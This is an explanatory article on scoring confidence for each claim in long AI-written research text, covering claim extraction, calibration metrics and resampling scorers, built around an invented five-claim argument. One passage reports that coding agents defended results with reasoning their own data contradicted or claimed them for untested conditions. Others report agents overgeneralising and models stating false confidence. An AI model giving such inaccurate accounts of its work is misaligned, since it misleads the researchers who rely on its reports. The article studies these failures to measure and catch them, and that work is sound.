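# Scoring and expressing confidence claim by claim in long AI-written research arguments

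## Why an argument needs a confidence for each claim

Claim-level confidence estimation is a family of methods for judging how likely each statement in a machine-written text is to be true. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for literature reviews, data analyses and whole research papers. These *long-form outputs* contain many claims, some much better founded than others. The methods split each text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can judge true or false on their own, and give each one a confidence.

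Research text is a hard case because its claims lean on one another. Take this short argument, which is invented (no such study exists):

> (1) An earlier paper found that removing duplicate documents from the training data made a small language model better at arithmetic.
> (2) In our experiment, removing duplicates cut the arithmetic error rate of a small model from 40% to 34%.
> (3) The error rate fell because the model could no longer memorise repeated answers and had to learn the procedure.
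> (4) The same improvement will appear in models a hundred times larger.
> (5) Developers should therefore remove duplicates before every large training run.

### One score hides the weak step

Suppose an AI system wrote this argument and attached a single confidence of 70%. That could mean 70% for each of the five claims, or 85% for four of them and 10% for the fifth, which gives the same average. If the citation (1) is the weak one, a reader can settle it by checking the earlier paper for a few minutes. If it is the prediction (4), a developer should run a trial on a mid-sized model before doing anything else. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that a reader who knows only that a response has a confidence of 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust.

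The best evidence that this matters in real research text comes from Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours and then writes scientific reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports, without showing them the code or papers it had cited. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret the two together.

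The sample is small. Those percentages fit a split of 55, 28 and 19 statements, so the last figure probably means that 11 of 19 were right, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, a reader who applied the overall 79.4% to every sentence would probably trust the interpretive ones too much, and the conclusion usually depends on them.

### What would make each claim true

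| Claim | What would make it true | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Cited result | The earlier paper reports this result, for this kind of model | The paper's text |
| (2) Own measurement | The experiment ran as described and gave these numbers | The logs and result files of that run |
| (3) Causal explanation | Preventing memorisation by some other route has the same effect, and rival explanations fail | New experiments; no reference text |
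| (4) Prediction | Much larger models improve as much | An experiment nobody has run; no reference text |
| (5) Recommendation | The benefit outweighs the cost, given what developers want | The other claims plus a judgement of costs; no reference text |

Only the citation (1) has an ordinary reference text, and a match with it shows that the earlier paper reports the result, but not that the result is right. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes one way a paper could report a wrong result: one AI system cites a claim that another generated, and the claim then reappears in the literature as a confirmation.

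The measurement (2) has to be checked against records from the right experiment, metric and run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents (models that run code and experiments on their own). About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files therefore misses most of the unsupported numbers; in their data it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. Their stricter checker left many sound numbers uncertified, so a failure to verify (2) is weak evidence that it is false.

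An explanation or prediction can be wrong even when the measurement it rests on is correct. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) had coding agents look for a timing signal that separates two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, in a simulated detector. In 7 of 28 attempts, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted, or claimed it for conditions it had never tested. For example, three agents noticed that electron light bunched early in each event's time range and concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst. When Eulig recomputed the burst over a fixed one-nanosecond window, muons had the sharper one. The agents' signal also faded from a clear separation at 10 metres to a tie at 25. Hedging did not correct these agents' explanations, because an honest remark about where a result holds (claim (4)) can accompany a false account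 of why it holds (claim (3)).

Human reviewers also object when agents generalize too far from their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed agent-written counterparts to two of their own papers and rejected both. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

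Claims like these often need finer labels than "true" or "false". *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) sorts claims in computer science papers under five labels: supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered. The "overstated" label is useful because it covers claims whose evidence supports only a weaker or narrower version. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes that every research claim should come with the stronger claim that its evidence does *not* support. For the measurement (2), that would be any statement about language models in general.

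### Why the field began with biographies

Most of the methods were developed on much easier text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *FActScore*. They had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic facts, and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of its facts that are supported: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search engine PerplexityAI. The procedure is still relevant, although those systems are long obsolete. They chose units smaller than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. FActScore measures truth rather than confidence, but it gave later researchers labels they could use to test confidence scores.

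Biographies are convenient because their facts are separate and documented. A wrong birthplace seldom makes a list of films wrong, and Wikipedia usually covers both. Min and colleagues explicitly assumed that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions fit the invented argument poorly. People can dispute the explanation (3) in good faith, the recommendation (5) matters more than the citation (1), and scientific papers often contradict one another. Min and colleagues suggested extending the method to scientific findings, with the literature as the source, but ruled out nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts. In the invented argument, that extension would cover only claim (1).

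### Being true, being confident and sounding confident

Whether a claim is true depends on the world. A model's *internal confidence* is an estimate of how sure the model is. Researchers derive it from repeated answers to the same prompt, the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or its activations (the numbers passing through the network). How confident a claim *sounds* depends on its wording, such as "because", "may", or an explicit "90%".

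A claim's truth, the model's internal confidence in it and the confidence expressed by its wording can easily fail to match. Asked ten times why the error rate fell, a model might give the memorisation explanation (3) in only four answers, yet write an unqualified "because" in each of those four. The explanation might still be true. Changing "because" to "perhaps because" would make the wording match the model's internal confidence, which researchers call *faithful calibration*, but would not affect whether the claim is true.

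*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a model that misstates the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and declares itself "100% confident". Current models still vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test in which models named the author of a text and gave a confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, stating 17.5% and getting 27% right. In *VIALS* (2026), a test on figures from the life sciences, no model got more than 30% right among the answers it had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence.

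Cautious wording can be just as uninformative, because if every sentence says "may", a reader can't tell from the wording which claim is weak. David Africa, the other reviewer of those agent-written papers, called the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Shorinwa and colleagues treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as mostly interchangeable, while *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Of the 159 papers it surveys, 146 test a score against correctness and only 6 test whether a model's own signals agree with one another.

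### Measuring whether a confidence is any good

Confidence scores can rank shakier claims below sounder ones, so that a reader knows what to check first. If the scores are also *calibrated*, a reader knows when checking is unnecessary. Calibration means that, for example, about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. A single claim can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because it is either true or false.

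*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts claims into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k, n is the total number of claims, aₖ is the share of claims in the group that are true, and cₖ is the group's mean confidence. A lower score is better.

The *Brier score* does not require grouping the claims. It is the average of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is again better, and the score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell true claims from false ones.

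*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a longer version of the invented report holds ten claims that someone has checked:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
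|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Four true claims and six false ones make 24 pairs. The true claim scores higher in 23 of them (the exception is a true claim at 0.92 and a false one at 0.93), so AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. The ranking is excellent, but the calibration is very poor. The five claims above 0.9 have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 80% of them are true, a gap of 0.15. The five below 0.9 have a mean confidence of 0.85 and none is true, a gap of 0.85. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.50, and the Brier score is about 0.45.

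A scorer that gave every claim 0.40, the actual share of true claims, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for finding the false claims. With the scores in the table, a reader who accepted every claim above 0.8 would accept six false ones, but checking claims from the lowest score up would find five of those six in the first five checks.

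Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, given enough checked examples. Rescaling that keeps the confidences in the same order can improve calibration, but it cannot repair a bad ranking. Abbasli and colleagues rescaled Mistral-7B's whole-answer confidences on trivia questions in this way, which lowered ECE from 0.044 to 0.010 and left AUROC at 0.621. A good AUROC does not show that the confidences are well calibrated, and of the 146 papers that Liang and colleagues found testing correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. A good ranking over claims pooled from many texts also does not guarantee a good ranking within one text.

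A whole text can also look better calibrated than its parts by these measures. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), the ECE of Llama3-8B on biographies was 5.6% for whole responses and 10.0% for single claims. The paper measured confidence in both cases by how often the model repeated a claim when it answered again. Part of this gap arises because averaging lets overconfidence in one claim cancel underconfidence in another. This hides errors that matter to readers, who act on particular claims. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical text, where calibration was harder to achieve for sentences than for whole reports.

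### From a text to scored claims

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pipeline that divides a response into sentences or claims, scores each one, and combines the scores into a figure for the whole. The paper notes that methods built for short answers generalise poorly to long text, because a score for one short span cannot show which of many claims is wrong. A system that reports to a reader must also express the scores in the text.

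In the invented argument, dividing means rewriting (3) to name the model and the experiment so that it makes sense alone. An error here undermines every later step. Scoring might then give 0.95 to the citation, 0.9 to the measurement, 0.5 to the explanation and 0.3 to the prediction. Combining these scores is difficult because a plain average ignores which claims depend on which. The recommendation (5) depends on the prediction (4), but it could still be right if the explanation (3) is wrong and larger models improve for some other reason. Expressed in words, the scored argument might read: "Removing duplicates cut the error rate from 40% to 34% in our small model. Less memorisation may be the reason. We have not tested larger models and would not count on the same gain there."

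## Dividing an argument into claims

A program that scores claims has to find them first. One sentence can hold several claims or none, and a sentence such as "It fell by six points" can't be understood on its own, so splitting the text into sentences is not enough. Most recent extractors use a language model to find the claims in several steps. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, one of the most careful of these extractors.

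### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and runs each sentence, along with some of the surrounding text, through three prompts.

In response to the first prompt, the model decides whether the sentence contains anything a fact-checker could verify, and deletes the parts that can't be verified. In a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it deletes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. The model answers three times, and a sentence goes forward only if the model finds something verifiable in at least two of those answers.

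The second prompt resolves ambiguity, which can come from words with an unclear reference ("they", "next year") or from sentences with two grammatical readings. For example, a sentence crediting AI with advances in energy and farming at Company A and Company B could mean that each company saw advances in both fields or in only one. If readers of the context would probably agree on one reading, the model rewrites the sentence so that it has only that reading. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

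The third prompt splits what remains into simple claims and rewrites each one so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. The model puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson do not grade claim extractors on how small their claims are, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. For example, "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" could be split to yield the claim "California exists". Very small claims are also hard to turn into good questions for the resampling methods that later score them.

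### What the tests reward

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. They tested *entailment* (if the text is true, the claim must be true), *coverage* (the claims include everything verifiable and nothing else) and *decontextualisation*.

For the last test, a model rewrote each claim with all the available context, and a checker then searched for evidence on both versions. A claim passed if the extra context made no important difference. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a podcast about electric vehicles, could fail because a search might show that Smith opposes regulation of something else.

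| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify's main advantage is its coverage. VeriScore misses almost half of the verifiable content, while SAFE and DnD extract claims from nearly every sentence, including opinions. Claimify's advantage in handling context is only about two percentage points.

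These tests are sensible for fact-checking, but they would give little warning of damage to a research argument. Under the coverage test, leaving out a forecast or a piece of advice counts as a success. A claim also passes the context test if the checker finds no support for either version, which happened for about one in ten Claimify claims. A web search would probably find nothing about an unpublished measurement such as (2) in the invented argument, so that claim would pass however much context it had lost.

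### What remains of the invented argument

Applying Claimify's written rules by hand to the five claims about duplicate documents gives roughly the following result, though a model's output might differ on the borderline cases.

| Claim | What probably remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Cited result | "An earlier paper found that removing duplicate documents from the training data made a small language model better at arithmetic" | Any citation mark, since the rules exclude citations |
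| (2) Own measurement | "[In the authors' experiment,] removing duplicates [from the training data] cut the arithmetic error rate of a small [language] model from 40% to 34%" | Very little |
| (3) Causal explanation | "The [arithmetic] error rate [of the small model] fell" | The explanation |
| (4) Prediction | Nothing | The whole claim |
| (5) Recommendation | Nothing | The whole claim |

The rules classify interpretation, speculation and advice as unverifiable, and usually exclude a sentence that summarizes the ones before it. In one published example, Claimify kept the statement that logging and mining threaten certain organisms, but deleted the warning that the organisms may not survive without conservation. In another, it rejected a sentence about the future of medicine because the word "could" marked it as speculative. A cautious author who changed "will appear" to "could appear" in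 prediction (4) would therefore make Claimify more likely to delete it.

Claimify's rules do keep forecasts attributed to someone else. They keep a sentence saying that economists expect a regulation to double production costs, because a fact-checker can find out whether economists said so. "Smith predicts the same improvement in larger models" would pass for the same reason, but checking it would establish only whether Smith made the prediction.

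The filter makes sense for fact-checking, since claims (4) and (5) have no reference text to check them against. But a claim can have a confidence without a reference text, and a research argument exists largely to make such claims. With the example scores from the previous section, the mean for claims (1) to (4) is 0.66. If the filter keeps only the first two, the mean rises to about 0.93, and the argument looks much better founded because its weakest claims have been removed. The same could easily happen with real reports, because interpretive statements were the least accurate kind in reports from Kosmos.

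Tools for scholarly text use similar filters. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The prompt it uses to extract claims allows only those that someone can check "against evidence or data".

### Losing "because", "if" and "may"

If explanation (3) passes the filter, an extractor might split it into three claims: the error rate fell, the model could no longer memorise repeated answers, and the model had to learn the procedure. All three could be true and the explanation still false, for instance if the error rate fell because many of the duplicates had contained wrong answers. The confidence in each claim therefore sets only an upper limit: the explanation cannot be more probable than its least probable claim, but it can be far less probable.

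When splitting a sentence into claims loses the link between them, each claim still follows from the original sentence and so passes the entailment test. The coverage test should detect the missing link, but it does not always do so. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, separate claims covered gene therapy's aim of treating genetic diseases, its delivery of corrected genes and its targeting of affected cells. No claim included the point that it treats the diseases *by* delivering the genes, yet the model that judged coverage marked this as covered.

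An extractor can turn a condition into an assertion. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) used the FActScore prompt to extract claims from medical answers. The extracted claims included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", although the original sentence was that doctors may recommend a specialist *if* certain tests are rare or uncommon. In a sample of three answers, 17 of the 75 extracted claims had lost a condition or modifier. A prompt written for medical text reduced this to 4 of 39.

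VeriScore lost no conditions in the same sample, but it extracted only ten claims. An extractor can evidently avoid distorting conditional advice by leaving most of it out. Over the full datasets, VeriScore extracted no claims from 15% of one set of medical answers and 54% of another.

Dropping an "unless" clause can distort a claim in the same way. If (4) read "the same improvement will appear in larger models unless their developers have already removed the duplicates", dropping the last clause would leave a much bolder prediction than the author made.

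Some extractors remove limits of scope by design. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, prompts a model to rephrase a study's result as "a general, verifiable claim". Applied to the measurement (2), this might produce "Removing duplicates from training data reduces arithmetic errors in language models". The experiment covered one small model, so low confidence in the new claim would reflect the extractor's exaggeration.

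Hedges are harder to handle. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) keeps them inside the claim, in the form "Drug A – may cause – Side effect X". This is faithful to the text but makes the score less useful. Almost anyone would give high confidence to "less memorisation *may* be the reason", but a reader wants to know how likely it is to be the reason. It would probably be better to score the unhedged claim and store the author's hedge beside it, so that a program could compare the hedge with the score.

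### Smaller claims or more context

A very small claim loses its context, but if an extractor adds the context back, one wrong detail can make the whole claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this by storing the core of the claim separately from its context. The core is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, has population of, 64.5 million). *Qualifiers* hold the limits, here the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. A checker marks the triple and each qualifier separately, and the score is the share that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two out of three instead of zero.

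This suits explanation (3) fairly well. The triple could record that the error rate fell, and a qualifier could give reduced memorisation as the cause. A checker could then accept the fall and reject the cause. Longer causal chains do not fit, because a qualifier can modify only the triple, not another qualifier. Partial credit is also doubtful when a report misstates the scope of a result. If a result holds for small models and a report claims it for large ones, the report is wrong on the point that matters most to a developer.

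Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. A language model used as a judge rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the source text, against 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for a system that uses plain triples. More of VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua). The only comparison with human factuality scores used biographies.

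In a separate test, the checker received short, complex claims with the relevant evidence, and it did best when the claims were not split. With the larger of two models, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2% on undivided claims and 85.9% on claims split with TriQua. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. A research report is too long to check in one piece, but these results suggest splitting it no further than necessary.

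Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three measures of how good a split is:

- Completeness = the probability, according to a classifier, that the extracted claims together support the original text
- Correctness = (number of extracted claims that the original supports) / (number of extracted claims)
- Semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

In the last formula, C is a cluster of claims that overlap in meaning, and P(C) is the share of claims in that cluster. Three distinct claims score log 3, or about 1.10. If two of them overlap, the score drops to 0.64, and an unsplit text scores zero. The measure therefore penalises repetition and rewards splitting.

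Completeness should fall when a split drops a "because", since the three pieces of (3) together do not state the explanation. But Huang trained the classifier on Wikipedia summaries and made the incomplete examples by deleting whole claims, so the training data is poorly suited to teaching it to detect a missing link between claims. Similarly, *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split (one assertion per claim, fidelity to the sentence, no missing entities and no near-duplicates), but none of them covers the relations between claims.

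Huang also used the three measures as rewards to train small extractors, but this did not improve fact-checking. The best checker had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7% on undivided claims and 72.4% on claims from the trained extractor.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have a model list the causal, temporal, comparative and other links in a sentence before splitting it. The model must then preserve those links in the claims. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for the right format, for claims that led a separate checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a quality checklist that included keeping necessary qualifiers. Over six test settings, the checker's average F1 was 71.8% with this model's claims, 69.8% with claims from VeriScore's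 prompt and 65.5% with claims from FActScore's. The trained model produced about 8 claims per text, compared with about 23 from FActScore's prompt.

The checklist mattered. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only the format and the checker's verdicts, the model learned to split less, and its F1 on a dataset unlike the training data was 64.9%, below the 68.6% it scored before training. Their comparisons vary the training but not the reasoning steps, so they do not show how much the list of links contributed. The first step still discards sentences without a verifiable claim, so it would probably remove (4) and (5) from the invented argument.

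### Keeping the argument as a graph

An extractor can also record the links between claims separately from the claims themselves. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, the model returns a list of atomic claims, a logical formula that connects them and, where relevant, a list of causal links between them. If the model fails to produce a valid split, the system treats the input as one claim.

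*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a whole argument into a graph and does not require its claims to be verifiable. The system picks out every passage that contributes to the argument and identifies the main conclusion. It then looks for passages that support or attack this conclusion, and repeats the search for each passage it finds. It also marks which premises work only in combination and adds unstated premises.

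In the invented argument, the recommendation (5) would be the main conclusion. The prediction (4) would support it, and the measurement (2) would support the prediction. The unstated premises might include "results on small models carry over to large ones" and "better arithmetic is worth the effort of removing duplicates". The recommendation depends heavily on both, but an extractor that only splits sentences would miss them.

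Unlike a plain list, a graph has arrows between claims, so it can also show an *undercut*, an objection that accepts a premise but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose someone points out that removing the duplicates also raised the share of arithmetic text in the training data. The measurement (2) is still correct, but it is much weaker evidence for the explanation (3), so the objection belongs on the arrow between them.

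The system did well on 42 short textbook arguments, which averaged about 330 characters. It found the right main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 80.6% of the links right, where enough of its passages matched the textbook's diagram to allow a comparison. Two annotators rated its unstated premises 2.86 out of 3 on average.

Longer texts were much harder. F1 for finding links was 20.8% on abstracts of clinical trials and 0.4% on student essays. These scores exaggerate the failure because a passage counts only if it begins and ends exactly where the human annotator's does. But even when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct passages, F1 rose only to 51.5% and 22.9%. They also noticed that the graphs varied considerably from run to run. A full research report is longer than any of these texts, so for now its graph is likely to contain many wrong or missing links.

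Developers usually ask another language model to review such graphs. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this on 112 short texts with human-annotated graphs. They inserted one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a claim that did not exist, or a circle of claims supporting one another. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of three runs.

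The language model also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them it gave different verdicts on identical input. A simple program finds all four kinds of defect in about a millisecond, with no false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak sensibly propose running such a program first and using the language model only for questions of meaning. Their experiment does not show how well the model handles those questions, since every inserted defect was one of form and no graph had more than ten nodes.

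The reviewer raised false alarms more often on graphs that contained an exception, the graph's equivalent of "unless", which is a bad sign for research text. It wrongly objected to 13.8% of these graphs and 5.6% of the others. In some cases it had mistaken a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

Bąba and Chudziak also had the model label the type of reasoning behind each link. They gave it no fixed list of labels, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained labels outside the standard classification. Where they had fixed the permitted values in advance, the model always kept to them. An extractor meant to preserve "because", "if" and "unless" should therefore have a closed list of link types, which a program can enforce. A person or a model must still judge whether a particular "because" is justified.

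## Scoring claims by resampling, tested on fact-checked answers

Once an extractor has split a text into claims, the most direct way to estimate a model's confidence in each one is to give the model the same prompt several more times and count how many of the new answers make the same claim. The answers differ because models pick their words partly at random. The method needs only the model's text, so anyone can use it on a commercial model.

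All such scorers assume that answers are more likely to be correct when they consistently resemble one another, an assumption that *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) states informally. This is reasonable for a biography, because a model trained on many documents that give a person's birthplace will usually repeat it, while a guessed birthplace will tend to change from one answer to the next. The assumption is much less clearly valid for an explanation or a forecast.

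### Counting how often a claim comes back

Early methods compared whole answers with each other, but long answers about the same subject look alike even when their details conflict. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each sentence of an answer with every resampled answer, and one variant does the same for each atomic claim. The comparison uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a small model that reads two texts and gives probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

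The confidence of a claim s is the average result over m new answers y₁ to yₘ:

c(s) = (1/m) × Σ η(yⱼ, s)

Here η can be any of three quantities, where pₑ is the probability of entailment and p꜀ the probability of contradiction:

- Entailment: pₑ
- Contrasted entailment, used in LUQ: pₑ / (pₑ + p꜀)
- Non-contradiction: 1 − p꜀

Take the explanation (3) from the invented argument, that the error rate fell because the model could no longer memorise repeated answers. Suppose the model answers the same prompt five more times and the classifier gives these invented probabilities:

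| New answer | Entails (3) | Neither | Contradicts (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same explanation | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gives it in other words | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reports the fall but no cause | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Blames wrong answers in the duplicates | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Credits a larger share of arithmetic text | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The entailment score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.38. Contrasted entailment gives 0.54 and non-contradiction gives 0.78. The explanation can therefore look doubtful or fairly safe based on the same five answers, depending mainly on how the scorer treats an answer that doesn't mention a cause.

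On biographies, confidence scores work better when answers that don't mention a claim count against it. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the share of all answers that support a claim with the share among only the answers that mention it. For Llama3-8B, the first score had an AUROC of 0.831 and an ECE of 10.0%, and the second had 0.642 and 37.4%. This is probably because other answers usually omit an invented detail, such as a prize the person never won, rather than directly contradict it.

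A claim's absence from other sampled answers is probably weaker evidence against it in research text. A report's most original point may appear in only one of five answers and still be correct.

### Matching, graphs and questions

Researchers have also tried three more elaborate methods.

NLI classifiers can struggle with long passages, so one approach splits the new answers as well and compares each claim only with its closest match in each of them:

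c(s) = (1/m) × Σ max η(s′, s), where s′ ranges over the sentences or claims of answer yⱼ

Zhang and colleagues did this with sentences and found that it predicted accuracy better than their original method. But using single sentences has a weakness for arguments. If an answer reports a fall in one sentence and its cause in the next, neither sentence alone entails the explanation.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, drew a graph instead. They pooled the distinct claims from several answers and connected each claim to every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's connections gives the simple consistency score again, but the graph also shows what else the supporting answers contain. *Closeness centrality* uses this information by measuring how few steps separate a claim from everything else in the graph. With m answers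 and n distinct claims, Bouchard and colleagues write it as:

closeness(s) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of the distances from s to all other nodes)

The numerator is the smallest possible sum, with one step to each answer and two to each other claim, so the highest score is 1. Suppose answer 1 contains claims A, B and C, answer 2 contains A and B, and answer 3 contains A and D. Claims C and D each appear in one of the three answers, so counting answers would score them equally. The distances from C add up to 15 and those from D to 17, which gives scores of 9/15 = 0.60 and 9/17 = 0.53. C scores higher because the answer that contains it shares more claims with the other answers.

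Jiang and colleagues found that closeness consistently beat simple counting in their tests. On biographies, with five answers per prompt, closeness had an AUROC of 0.892 for GPT-3.5 and 0.843 for GPT-4, while counting had 0.835 and 0.812. They also found that false claims tend to lie further from other claims in the graph.

The last approach questions the model about each claim separately. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model turns each claim into questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times. An algorithm clusters these answers and the original claim by meaning, then computes their semantic entropy, −Σ P(C) log P(C). Huang uses the same formula for extracted claims, but here P(C) is the share of answers in cluster C. High entropy indicates doubt about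 the claim. The entropy is 0 if all four answers agree, 0.56 if three agree and one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ.

Asking a question keeps the answers on the same subject. If the model instead rewrote the next sentence of a biography, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, and the scorer would count the change of subject as doubt. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 150 hand-labelled claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true.

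### Five models and 900 prompts

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these scorers. They gave five models 500 prompts asking for biographies and 400 asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered every prompt once and then ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the original answers into claims and checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

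The labels seem reasonably reliable. When GPT-4o also graded samples of the claims, it agreed with Gemini on 89–92% of them. But the grader had to mark a claim as wrong if the article didn't mention it, so some of the "false" claims are probably true.

Before scoring any claims, Bouchard and colleagues removed the subjective ones. They prompted a model to look for words such as "better" and "important" and to judge whether people could reasonably disagree. For Llama 4 Maverick, going by the published counts, this removed about a quarter of the claims in biographies and 3% of those about science and geography. The same filter would almost certainly remove the recommendation (5) from the invented argument, and might well remove the explanation (3) and prediction (4). The claim-level results therefore don't show how well resampling scores judgements of this kind.

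The table gives AUROC for the best scorer of each type on the remaining claims.

| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: graph | Biographies: questions | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: graph | Science and geography: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
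| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Simple entailment was the best scorer in three of the ten cases and within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. The advantage that Jiang and colleagues found for graphs therefore largely disappeared. Their simple count used yes-or-no verdicts, so with five answers it could take only a few values, and many claims tied. The entailment score in the newer study averages probabilities, which leaves few ties for a graph to break. That may explain part of the difference, though the models and prompts also changed.

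Entailment also needs far fewer extra model calls. For an answer with 25 claims and ten resampled answers, it needs 11, compared with 31 for the graph method and about 175 for the question method. Most of the benefit comes from the first few resampled answers. Going from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05–0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

The question scorers did worse than asking the model how likely each claim was to be right, which had an AUROC of 0.58–0.69. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the small size of claims such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one, but the question contains it. A question about the original sentence,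 which lists all five professions, works better. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which probably helped their result.

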